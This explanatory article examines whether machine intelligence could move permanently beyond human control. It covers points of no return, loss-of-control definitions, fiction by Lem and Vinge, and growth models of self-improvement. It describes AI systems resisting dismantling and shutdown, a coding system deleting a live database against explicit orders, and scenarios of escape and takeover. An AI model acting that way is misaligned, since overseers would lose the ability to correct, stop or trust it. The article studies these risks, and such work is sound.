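# Whether machine intelligence could pass beyond human reach for good

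## What the claim says, and what a point of no return is

The hypothesis that machine intelligence could pass beyond human reach for good usually holds that artificial intelligence (AI) systems could eventually improve until people can neither follow their thinking nor undo what they have become. Some versions add a new computing paradigm, such as quantum computers or brain-like chips in place of ordinary digital ones. The mathematician I. J. Good argued for an early version in 1965, and the novelist Vernor Vinge made the idea widely known in a 1993 essay. People who run AI companies now voice it in public.

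On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, published a long post on the subject. Two days earlier Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the rival company Anthropic, had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers, found with the company's model Claude. Wang took the proof to mean that intelligence is no longer the limit on AI. In the passages printed in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, Wang expected AI to end up "vastly outperforming the best humans" and to speed up nearly every field "at a pace beyond what humans can understand or monitor". Wang also found it "hard to imagine" that people could keep control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement".

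Common Dreams, an American news site, reported this as a warning that humanity is approaching "a technological point of no return", which is the site's phrase, not Wang's. Wang wrote that what people do over the next year will matter greatly. A day later, he added that "this path is not inevitable", in a follow-up that appears in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). Someone can think the next year is very important without thinking that any options will be lost when it ends.

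Wang's post runs together three claims that can be true or false separately:

- Machines will outrun people, doing nearly everything better than the best of them.
- People will be unable to understand the machines, or what the machines produce.
- People will be unable to recover. Once they have lost the direction of events, they will not get it back.

Each of these can occur without the others. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any person, but people understand how it works. Doctors gave patients aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, but they could have stopped at any time. Australia has never managed to get rid of cane toads, though they have very little intelligence.

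So evidence for one claim is not necessarily evidence for the next, and Wang's evidence is uneven. The Riemann proof bears mostly on outrunning. Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...'* reported that Wang described the proof as the work of "an alien mind that we don't understand". But The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* reported that the proof had also passed several computer-based checks. Such checks can establish that a result is correct without anyone understanding why. This happens more and more often in mathematics, where people and AI systems can write a proof in a programming language such as Lean so that a small program checks every step, whether or not any person has followed the argument. Wang also moves between two obstacles to understanding, speed and strangeness. Slowing down would help with speed but might not help with strangeness.

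The post offers the least on recovery. "Hard to imagine" only describes how hard something is to imagine, and Wang applied the phrase to extreme cases: self-improvement with no constraints at all, or a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. Even in those cases, Wang was writing about keeping control, not about whether people who had lost it could regain it.

### Superintelligence, self-improvement and the singularity

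A superintelligence is an intelligence that far exceeds the best human performance in nearly every intellectual task. The term refers only to a level of ability, however a system reaches it. Common Dreams includes self-improvement in its definition, but whether superintelligence requires self-improvement is a question for evidence, since people could in principle build such a system themselves, step by step.

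Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build the next. NDTV's *Meta AI Chief Alexandr Wang Warns Of 'Superintelligence'* (2026) gives a narrower meaning, the stage at which models can advance without human input. Whether the process has already begun depends on which meaning is used. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the use of AI tools in AI research as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", while granting that this is not the same as a system rewriting its own code unaided. Altman thought that AI-assisted research might also discover new computing substrates, which is one way a new paradigm could arise.

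An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement in which each round comes faster or brings larger gains than the last. If each round brought smaller gains, AI systems could keep improving their successors for years and progress would still slow.

"Singularity" is the loosest of these words. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI risk, sorted the people who use it into three schools, and a reference page on the discussion site LessWrong names the best-known members of each. The accelerating change school (Ray Kurzweil) holds that technological change feeds on itself and follows smooth curves. The event horizon school (Vinge) holds that nobody can foresee what happens once minds greater than human ones are at work. The intelligence explosion school follows Good. The first two are hard to reconcile, because smooth curves would make forecasting easier, while Vinge argues that forecasting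 fails. The sense that matters most for human reach is close to Vinge's. In this sense, the technological singularity is a supposed moment after which people can no longer foresee the changes that greater-than-human intelligence drives.

"Singularity" and "event horizon" both come from the physics of black holes, where they name different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) describes a black hole as a region of spacetime from which nothing, not even light, can escape. The event horizon is the boundary of that region, and things can cross it only inwards. A singularity is a breakdown in spacetime, typically at the centre of the black hole. On the most widely accepted account, some paths through a singular spacetime stop, so an observer travelling along one would reach its end after a finite time. Many physicists read this as a sign that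 general relativity, which predicts singularities, has reached its limits there, while others expect new physical phenomena.

Applied to AI, the horizon stands for having no way back, and the singularity stands for a theory that stops giving answers. Neither implies the other. People regularly fail to predict the results of decisions they could easily reverse, and they can foresee where an irreversible decision leads. When a theory fails, the limitation is also in the theory, and somebody may find a better one. The two ideas are confused partly because an observer outside a horizon cannot see in. Vinge's school takes its name from that property, whereas writers who warn of a point of no return need the horizon to be something that can be crossed in only one direction.

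Altman used both images in one essay, which opens with "we are past the event horizon" and later describes a singularity that "happens bit by bit" along one smooth curve. The images are hard to reconcile, because a horizon is a line to cross and a smooth curve has no special point on it. Altman also did not mean that people had lost anything for good, since the same essay describes them adapting, setting rules and spreading the benefits. The Debrief's *We Are Past the Event Horizon* then merged the two images, reporting that, according to Altman, the singularity is here. Mint's *Elon Musk says 'super intelligence has arrived'* reported that Musk wrote "Welcome to the Singularity" on the day of Wang's post. Musk's claim was about how capable the machines had become, and it did not address whether there was a way back.

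### When it becomes too late

The horizon image is accurate in one respect, because a point of no return can come before its consequences. In general relativity, a traveller falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special on crossing the horizon and would meet the consequences later. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI development, made a similar point about AI in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020). He defined the date that matters as the day on which people trying to reduce the risk from AI "lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". Machines might take political control years afterwards.

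The argument began as career advice. Someone choosing training that will become useful in fifteen years should compare that date with the last date on which the training could still help. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, a company has built a superhuman AI agent and still keeps it contained, but nobody knows how to give it acceptable goals. Other developers will soon have their own version, and there is no time left to persuade them of the danger. They will release theirs, and only another system just as unsafe would be strong enough to oppose it. The machines don't rule anything yet, and conquest might take years, but people can already do nothing useful to stop them. In another example, people fail to recover even though no AI has surpassed them in general ability. AI tools for persuasion, otherwise unimpressive, have damaged public debate so badly that no government will take the risk seriously.

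Kokotajlo allowed that influence might drain away over several years, and that the draining might have begun already.

The sharpest criticism came from a commenter under Kokotajlo's post, who accepted the practical advice but objected to treating the point of no return as a feature of the world. Suppose a 1 kg ball is dropped from rest. The moment after which nobody can stop it from hitting the ground depends on what there is to stop it with. Suppose that is a net that can hold anything with a momentum below X kilogram-metres per second. (The commenter wrote of force, but the calculation works only for momentum.) The ball gains 9.8 units of momentum every second, so the moment comes X/9.8 seconds after the drop. A net rated at 19.6 leaves two seconds, and one twice as strong leaves four. The commenter wrote that it would be odd to treat the deadline as a pre-existing fact and use it to work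 out how strong a net to buy.

Kokotajlo agreed, and replied that the post had already tied the point to a "we", some group of people whose influence could shrink drastically. The commenter objected that real-world influence is so tangled that there is probably no identifiable point. A takeover would be a physical event with a date, the commenter argued, but influence over AI had been declining since OpenAI's founding, or since Norbert Wiener failed to drop everything for the problem in 1960, or since the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. Kokotajlo answered that the definition starts from the influence people have now, however much they had before, and marks the time when they lose most of it.

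The commenter and Kokotajlo disagreed less than the length of their exchange suggests. The commenter seems right that the phrase means little by itself, and Kokotajlo seems right that planners need something like it. A definition that meets both concerns is that a point of no return is the time after which a given group, with given means, can no longer change an outcome much, even if the outcome comes later. By that standard, many public warnings are incomplete. Common Dreams also cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's view that the US Congress has "maybe a year" left to act. Hinton at least names a group, so readers can ask what Congress could do this year that it could not do in two years. Wang spoke of humanity in general, and the Berkeley statistician Will Fithian complained in the same report that Wang gave no hint of an alternative course. As in the ball example, the point can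 move earlier or later. Better tools for oversight would push it later, just as a stronger net would.

In *AI Timelines and Points of no return* (2025), Gabriel Alfour, a writer on AI policy, distinguished two points of no return. At the hard point, AI systems are powerful enough to prevent people from turning them off. At the soft point, people could turn them off but do not want to, because the systems have become too entangled with the economy, the armed forces, diplomacy or people's love lives. Alfour thought the soft point was about as irrecoverable as the hard one and likely to come sooner.

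A commenter objected that political will can return after a shock, so a lack of it today would not be a point of no return. Mass unemployment could lead voters to elect opponents of AI, for instance, or the Chinese leadership could decide that superintelligence has to be stopped and use the power of the state to stop it. Alfour conceded that the wording was poor and said the intended case was one in which everything has become "so captive" that no independent will to govern remains.

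That reply keeps the idea viable and makes it much harder to establish. People's present unwillingness to give up AI is easy to observe, but Alfour now has to show lock-in, a state of the world that, once reached, keeps itself in place for a very long time. That requires explaining why dependence on AI would keep people unwilling to give it up through elections, recessions and changes of leadership, and nobody does this in the exchange under Alfour's essay. The hard and soft points also need different evidence. Tests of whether AI systems can resist shutdown are relevant to the hard point. The soft point depends on politics and economics, so no test of a model will settle it.

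### Degrees of lost control

Policymakers mostly use another term, loss of control, for a situation, temporary or permanent, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. At Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works on loss of control and related risks. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official or expert definitions, and 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the cost of the damage. From these they distinguished three degrees of loss of control. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, is fairly easy to contain, and costs less than about $1.4 billion, a threshold they adapted from a US government assessment of national risks. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult and perhaps very expensive to contain. Strict loss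 of control is permanent and as severe as possible. Their example is human extinction, which is the outcome in 4 of the 12 scenarios.

The scheme is meant to separate how bad an event is (severity) from how hard it is to interrupt (persistence), but the available data do not fully allow this. Stix and colleagues found so little on persistence in the literature that they used the same dollar estimate for both, so their chart could not show a harm as both mild and permanent. They also left out human disempowerment, in which people survive without any real say over their future, because they considered it too uncertain to handle. That choice is understandable for a study that needed prices, but it excludes the case that Alfour's soft point describes, in which people are not extinct but nobody has contained anything.

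Official definitions also differ on permanence. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, a joint assessment by experts from many countries, requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coding system that wiped a company's live database after being explicitly told to change nothing. The incident arguably meets the European definition, but it does not meet the report's because people easily regained control. Two officials could therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether loss of control has already happened. Even "no clear path" is weaker than "no path", since people sometimes recover from situations they saw no way out of.

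Most descriptions of permanent loss are scenarios, which are stories of how events could unfold that their writers consider possible but not necessarily likely. Stix and colleagues collected dozens of them and declined to estimate the likelihood of any. A forecast gives a probability for a dated, clearly defined event so that others can score it later, for example "A 10% chance that a court orders an AI system shut down before 2031 and the developer is unable to comply." "Humanity will pass the point of no return by 2031" is not yet a forecast, because nobody could say on the last day of 2030 whether it had come true.

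## Stories and essays about machine minds that leave people behind

Novelists and essayists described greater minds parting permanently from people long before anyone could measure anything relevant, and much of the language in today's warnings comes from their work. The accounts differ most in how contact ends. The greater minds may become unintelligible, lose interest in people, physically leave, or push people aside.

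### A strategist that stops caring about strategy

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem began publishing the fullest version of this idea, *Golem XIV*, in the 1970s. It is presented as a book of lectures by a military computer. In *Imaginary Magnitude*, Lem adds a foreword, rules for visitors and an afterword dated 2047, all supposedly by people who dealt with the machine.

In the story, the US government wants a computer strategist that will guarantee American supremacy. Engineers stop designing computers by hand and let a national network breed them, which produces sixty-five generations in barely ten years. A defender of the project compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction, because a machine below a certain threshold can never improve itself, while above it the improvement sustains itself. Golem XII measures a general's intelligence and then refuses to work with the general, so its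 owners dismantle it. Its successor, Golem XIV, tells a panel of officers and experts that it has no interest in Pentagon doctrine or America's place in the world, and it doesn't give way when they threaten to dismantle it too. Honest Annie, a more powerful machine of a different design, takes nine months of lessons and then stops answering anyone. The government has spent $276 billion on machines that prefer philosophy to war. Someone at the Pentagon orders soldiers to take both machines apart, but the guards refuse to allow it, and the Pentagon eventually lends the machines permanently to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

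Golem lectures at MIT. It can model a visitor's mind well enough to predict what the visitor will say some time later, but nobody can do the same to Golem. In the early days it often loses its audience by suddenly speaking at its own level. It later learns to hold back, but most of what it says still can't be published, because only specialists, or no living person, could follow it. In its last lecture, Golem explains the difficulty by saying that a person can appear to a chimpanzee as a keeper, a runner or a juggler, but not as a priest or a mathematician. Every kind of mind, Golem claims, lives between "zones of silence" that it cannot cross, so people can go on learning without limit, but "only in a human way". A higher mind can still reach a lower one by using the lower one's picture of the world, as Golem does in its lectures.

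Golem struggles to understand Annie, much as people struggle to understand Golem. Annie is the only being that seems to impress it, yet Golem gets little out of their contacts and complains that Annie tells it no more than it could have guessed. Some of the MIT scientists conclude that people, Golem and Annie stand on three ascending levels of intellect. In Lem's picture, any mind, human or not, would fail to understand a mind far enough above its own.

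A few hours after the last lecture, at 2:10 a.m., both machines start drawing extra power. Golem draws 90% of its permitted maximum for nine minutes, then stops drawing power and never speaks again. A month later, investigators find a worn contact and faint radioactivity, and most think the machines deliberately damaged themselves so that nobody could revive them. The narrator of the afterword, who had worked with Golem for years, cannot tell whether the two left on some invisible journey or met with disaster while trying to reach a higher level of intelligence. The public soon forgets about them.

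People in the story fail to keep up with the machines or to understand them, but it is less clear whether they could have recovered control. For most of the book they seem able to destroy the machines and choose not to. The afterword reveals that a secret group, the Humanity Salvation Squad, had repeatedly tried to blow them up. First the brakes of the group's truck jammed, and then a radio failed. Two members came down with meningitis, others were caught in a fire, and finally four died when their dynamite went off early. Each accident happened farther from MIT. The narrator suspects that Annie was brushing the attackers away like flies, but admits having no proof. If the suspicion is right, the point of no return, at least for people with only a truck and some dynamite, came before the machines fell silent, and nobody in authority noticed it. The loss of control in the story is also both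 permanent and, for nearly everyone, harmless, a combination that the scheme by Stix and colleagues did not include.

### Minds that people can no longer follow

Ted Chiang's one-page story *Catching crumbs from the table*, published in *Nature*, is written as an editorial in a future scientific journal. The editor in Chiang (2000) has not received a report of original research for 25 years. Original research is now the work of "metahumans", people whose parents chose a gene therapy for them before their brains began to form. Metahumans share their findings through a direct digital link between brains, and the translations into ordinary language puzzle even the most brilliant human readers. Human scientists have therefore turned to interpreting metahuman work. Some decipher publications, and others take devices apart to learn the principles behind them. A few observe metahuman laboratories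 from a distance, using a neutrino detector that is itself a metahuman device nobody can explain.

This world has an economy of abundance, and the editor sees no competition between humans and metahumans and no threat of human extinction. Humans can also interpret metahuman research to some extent, since experiments have confirmed one reading of metahuman papers that were ten years old. *Science as Hermeneutics* (2020), a post on the physics blog 4gravitons, called the arrangement "oddly familiar", and scientists do already spend much of their time working out what other people's results mean.

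Chiang and Lem give different reasons why people are left behind. Golem's listeners lack the right kind of mind, while Chiang's scientists mainly lack the link, which works only with a brain that had the therapy before birth. Chiang's barrier might be removable, and the story's editor hopes that human research might find a way to upgrade adult minds gradually. The story contains no superintelligent machines, so only the relationship between its two groups can be applied to AI.

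Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, argued for a stronger barrier and meant it as a factual claim. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) starts from the premise that technology will soon create intelligence greater than any human's. He names four routes: AI, computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He expected such intelligence by 2030, based mostly on the steady growth of computing power.

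Vinge expects an intelligence explosion once such minds drive progress. He compares it with an earlier jump, when humans became able to test solutions in their heads, often thousands of times faster than natural selection tests them by letting animals live or die. He thinks that even terrified governments could not prevent the explosion, because whoever held back would give the advantage to someone else. He also thinks that confinement would fail, because a machine that thinks a million times faster than the people guarding it would have almost two years to plan for every minute that passes outside. Building strict rules into a machine would make it less capable than machines without them, and competition would favour the unrestricted machines.

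Vinge thinks nobody can foresee what comes after superhuman intelligence, because it may differ from ours in quality as well as speed. He calls a human-like mind that merely runs fast "weak superhumanity" and a mind of a better kind "strong superhumanity". A dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand dog years would probably never arrive at a human insight. People predict events by testing what-ifs against their models of the world and other people, and Vinge expects those models to fail for strongly superhuman minds. Such minds might copy and merge parts of themselves, so even the idea of a separate self with its own interests might not apply to them. He says writers of technically careful science fiction were the first to notice the problem, because their job was to extrapolate in detail and they found "an opaque wall across the future".

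The dog comparison makes it plausible that lesser minds miss a great deal, but it is weaker than it looks because a dog can still predict when its owner will feed it. Vinge admits in the essay that he has only analogies for the period just after the singularity. He also makes several predictions about what would follow the singularity, including that the new minds would not be anybody's tools.

Vinge cites the mathematician John von Neumann as a forerunner. The evidence is one sentence in a 1958 tribute by Stanislaw Ulam, a fellow mathematician, who recalled a conversation about technical progress that seemed to be approaching a singularity "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". The sentence does little to support the claims for which writers on AI usually quote it. It is Ulam's paraphrase, and Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress, not superhuman intellects.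 It also describes human affairs changing beyond recognition, which people might well foresee.

### Minds that leave and minds that take over

In its last lecture, Golem describes how a mind might grow. Such a mind needs denser matter to think faster, so it turns itself into something like a small star and then keeps shrinking until it is about to become a black hole. Golem wonders whether every exit from the universe has to mean destruction, even if none allows a return.

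The futurist John Smart has seriously defended a similar idea. *The Transcension Hypothesis* (2012) proposes that advanced civilisations turn inward, towards ever smaller, denser and more efficient forms of computing, and end up in conditions like those of a black hole instead of spreading through the galaxy. This would explain why astronomers have found no sign of them. The main difficulty is that every civilisation would have to turn inward. If 999 in a thousand did so and one spread instead, that one could in time reach a great many stars, and others would notice it. Each civilisation would also have to keep all of its own factions from expanding.

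People might hope that superintelligent machines would lose interest in them, as Golem did, but if most did and a few did not, people on Earth would still have to live with the few. In a later discussion, Vinge suggested that superintelligences might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where data can move faster, but added that "second and third rate superhumans" might still be stuck in human territory.

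Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected machines to displace people and welcomed it. In *Mind Children* (1988), he described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, who would eventually make their own way while their ageing parents faded out. In another of his scenarios, which Vinge summarised, old-style humans keep the Earth while harsh competition prevails everywhere else. Calling machines our offspring implies that their succession is good. But someone could accept all of Moravec's predictions and still consider the outcome a catastrophe, because parents who are glad to be succeeded usually have some reason to think their children share what they care about.

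Vinge's 1993 essay treats human extinction as one possibility and perhaps not the most frightening one, since greater minds might also use minds of roughly human ability as components. By 2007 he was more hopeful. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary of a talk (Long Now, 2007), he doubted that AIs would exterminate people and thought they would keep humans as a backup, because human minds can work without massive connectivity. When his host asked how long the AIs would be clever enough to kill everyone but not yet wise enough to refrain, Vinge said about four hours.

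### Objections from Vinge's readers

The most useful early criticism came from *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), a debate that the economist Robin Hanson organised. He invited 34 people to comment, 13 did so, and Vinge answered them.

Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, argued that most people would not take part in a singularity and would hardly notice one. In physics, an equation that predicts an infinite quantity often gives a finite one once it includes some form of resistance, such as friction. Benford expected a singularity to meet resistance too, from glitches and failures of power or support. He argued that even a group that passed beyond everyone's understanding would still have bodies or hardware to protect from an envious public, and would have to deal with the people left behind in order to command physical power.

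In *Singularity*, the physicist Nielsen (1998) drew from this the point that change could be very fast for the individuals who go through it and slow for society as a whole, so each pace needs its own argument. But he doubted the main claim, because a superintelligence might find ways around the resistance, and even if glitches interrupted the process, they might only delay it. Vinge replied that the departed minds would soon have their own infrastructure. Lem had already described this possibility in his story, where Annie generates its own energy, so nobody can disable it by cutting off the electricity.

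Benford seems right that there would be a period of dependence, and Vinge gave no reason why it should be short. How long it lasts depends on who runs the power stations and chip factories, which people can observe and influence. Dependence does not guarantee a way back, however, because the machines may be working to end it. Benford's picture of unaffected bystanders is also only one possible outcome, and it requires the departing minds to want nothing that people are using.

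Vinge noted that the commentators objected most often to his claim that the future would be unknowable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom observed that if nothing could be known about the world after the singularity, people would have no reason to steer towards a good version of it. In the email discussion that followed, Finney (1998) suggested that even if people were like ants to the new minds, they might still predict some of what those minds did, as ants can with humans. Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" was keeping clever people from thinking past a certain point, and asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who used it that way.

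Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" for the strong claim, though his intuition still favoured it. He was prepared to defend a milder claim, that progress would become harder to understand than in the past. He liked speculating about superhuman minds, and he wrote that if the transition was gradual, "it is a matter of life and death that we do so". But in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) again said that events after the singularity would be as unimaginable to people "as opera is to a flatworm". The milder claim is much easier to believe, but it does not support the idea of a limit that human understanding cannot pass, and it leaves room for planning.

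### Reasoning from fiction

Lem's *Golem XIV* describes in detail a machine that is beyond human control and does not want to rule. A story can show that such an idea is coherent, so the book is a good answer to the claim that any such machine must want power. But the example is limited, since Golem is indifferent to power only because Lem decided so. Lem said that writing the lecture led him to conclude that a brain can be separated from a personality. That conclusion concerns what he could imagine, and engineers might still find that the two always occur together.

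Authors also have their own reasons for choosing an ending. In *Stanislaw Lem, Rationalist and Visionary*, Jarzębski (1977) found that Lem's serious fiction from 1959 onwards regularly confronts its characters with things they cannot understand. In the detective novel *The Investigation*, a statistician correctly predicts when and where corpses will next go missing, but nobody ever learns why they do. A reader who knew these books would expect Golem to fall silent without an explanation, whatever real computers turned out to be like. Writers also choose endings for drama. In notes for a talk, Vinge (2005) remarked that a sudden takeoff, with the whole transition taking perhaps less than 100 hours, offers "lots of fun stories". If sudden catastrophes are more fun to write about, writers will publish more stories about them, so the number of such stories is almost no evidence of how likely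 the catastrophes are.

Detail in a story can't make its outcome more probable either. The probability that two things both happen is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first, so it can never be higher than the probability of the first alone. A plot with ten turns, each 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, has about an 11% chance of coming true as written. Yet people often judge a more detailed story to be more likely. In an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, one group of professional forecasters estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second group gave the higher probability, although its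 event was a special case of the first group's.

This counts against a particular plot more than against its ending, because many plots can lead to the same ending. Vinge relied on this when he offered his four routes to superhuman intelligence as a reason for confidence. To estimate the probability of the ending, someone would have to add up the probabilities of all the routes, including those nobody has written about, and subtract any overlap, but stories don't provide those probabilities.

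Stories are better at suggesting what to look for. In the 1998 debate, Vinge sketched a future in which the singularity never comes because software improves far more slowly than hardware, and asked how people could tell which future they were in. He would bet on stagnation if engineers kept specifying large systems step by step, but thought the singularity more likely if they turned to unpredictable, more biological methods. Developers now train the most capable AI systems on data instead of writing their rules by hand, which is roughly the second sign. This supports Vinge's expectation that machines would surpass people, but has no bearing on whether people could recover control. Vinge acknowledged that his scenarios contradicted one another, which is acceptable for scenarios but not for a set of forecasts. He also warned against claiming that something is both good and inevitable, a combination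 his own side favoured, because he thought such claims had helped many ideologies succeed whether or not they were true.

Good and Vinge both thought fiction had noticed a real question before most scholars did, though neither treated a story as evidence for any particular answer. In his 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion, Good found it curious that people outside science fiction so seldom raised the problem of keeping such a machine under control, and he added that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously. Vinge left those two sentences out of the middle of the passage when he quoted it. Lem got much of the technology wrong, but he had readers thinking about a machine that outgrows the purpose its builders gave it decades before any laboratory had a system on which to test the idea.

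## Mathematical models of runaway self-improvement

Vinge took the idea of an intelligence explosion from I. J. Good, who argued for it in a single paragraph of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In numbered steps, the argument is:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can, by definition, far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
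3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good gives no reason for the last step. An explosion requires each improvement to make the next at least as easy, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, object to Good's "unquestionably" for this reason. Each round may instead bring smaller gains than the one before, because ideas become harder to find or because the process runs short of something that cleverer machines can't supply.

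The philosopher David Chalmers made the missing premise explicit. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, writes AI for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and AI+ for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++ is as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
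3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Every line includes the exception "absent defeaters", which covers disasters, unwillingness and deliberate prevention, so the conclusion is compatible with people deciding to stop.

Chalmers supports the first premise partly by pointing to evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight. The second premise assumes that engineers can extend whatever method they used, for instance by improving a learning algorithm. Human reproduction is not extendible in this way, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. The argument depends most on the third premise, which rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: whenever intelligence rises, skill at designing intelligent systems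 rises in proportion. If a 10% gain instead led to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence would keep rising, but the total gain would never exceed about 21%.

The thesis only has to hold long enough to produce superintelligence. Chalmers suggests a hundredfold increase in intelligence as one possible mark of this, and 49 generations would be enough if each were 10% more intelligent than the last. But Chalmers offers little evidence that the thesis would hold even that long. The main example is that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person would design nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad, the most thorough critic of this reasoning, replies in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the example comes from the very start of computing,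 before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. Thorstad adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and still unable to design a computer. Both replies count against the thesis as Chalmers states it, but they do not show that it is false.

### The simplest growth equation

A single equation shows how much depends on the missing premise:

dI/dt = k·I^p

Here I is the level of machine intelligence, on a scale where the starting level is 1, and t is the time in years. The derivative dI/dt is how fast I is rising at a given moment. The constant k sets the speed at the start, and the exponent p sets how strongly the current level affects further progress. If p is 0, there is no feedback and I rises by the same amount every year. If p is 1, I rises by the same percentage every year, as the proportionality thesis implies when all generations take equally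 long. The percentage shrinks as I grows if p is below 1, and increases if p is above 1.

Suppose that k is 0.5, so that I starts by growing at a rate of 50% a year whatever the value of p.

| p | I after 1 year | I after 4 years | Time until I reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 4 | 36 years |
| 1 | 1.65 | 7.4 | 9.2 years |
| 1.5 | 1.78 | infinite | 3.6 years |

After a year, someone who could measure intelligence only to within 10% could not tell which of the three cases they were in. A p below 1 rules out an explosion, but machines could still get far ahead of people over a few decades, because even the slowest case eventually reaches 100.

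Growth becomes infinite because each doubling is quicker than the last. When p is 1.5, the first doubling takes 1.17 years, the second 0.83 and the third 0.59. Each takes about 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings take exactly four years in total. Yudkowsky made a similar argument in 1996, which Chalmers quotes. If computing speed doubles every two years of the designers' subjective time, and the designers are themselves computers, the doublings take two years, then one year, then six months, and so on, which also adds up to four years.

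No machine will be infinitely intelligent on that date, because it would have only finite matter and energy, so the equation must stop describing the machine at some point before the four years are up. The equation can't be used to predict the value of I at that point, which could be 3 or 3 million. One way to repair the equation is to multiply the right-hand side by (1 − I/M), where M is the highest level that can be reached. Growth then slows to zero as I approaches M. But while I is far below M, the two versions give almost the same curve, so early data are of very little use for estimating M.

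### The population that was due to become infinite

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, fitted an equation of this kind to the number of people in the world. Their result, in the journal *Science*, was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the world population and t is the calendar year. The bottom of the fraction reaches zero at 2026.87, which is Friday 13 November 2026, and N becomes infinite. In terms of the simple equation, p is about 2.

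They also proposed a mechanism to explain the curve. Animals that can only compete for food should multiply more slowly as they become more crowded, but people can communicate and work together against nature, so a larger population might grow faster. The 24 population estimates they used covered nearly two thousand years and typically lay within about 7% of the curve. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used the method to predict the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

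According to Willms in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the population was still above the formula's prediction in 1994. A plot in *End of the world in 2026?* shows it falling below the curve around 2000. For 2020, the formula gives nearly 27 billion people, but the actual population was below 8 billion. Thorstad, who uses the case as a warning about AI, cites a United Nations projection that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

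The main reason was that birth rates fell. As the Albanian fact-checkers Faktoje (2024) point out, population growth has been slowing since the 1960s, about three decades before the total departed from the predicted curve. Anyone who checked only the total in 1994 would have thought the prediction was doing well. The three engineers had called for smaller families, but they thought this would require a deliberate control mechanism that would be extraordinarily difficult to set up. Their equation had no term for people choosing to have fewer children, which weakened the feedback from population size to growth. Chalmers's "defeaters" allow for such choices in the case of AI.

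The exponent had also changed before. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko found that population growth was exponential (p = 1) from 10,000 BCE until around 1700, when it took the form that reaches infinity in a finite time. So a good fit to one period doesn't establish that p will stay the same in the next.

### Returns to research

Recent models use research and its results in place of intelligence, which nobody knows how to measure on a single scale. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) considered whether AI progress could accelerate through better software alone, without more chips. They wrote for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

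Suppose AI systems do all AI research. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who improve the software further, but ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Whether progress speeds up depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. If r is 1, doubling the total research doubles the number of AI researchers, so the next doubling takes as long as the last. If r is above 1, the workforce more than doubles and the next doubling comes sooner; if r is below 1, it takes longer. This is the simple equation again, with total research in place of I and r in place of p.

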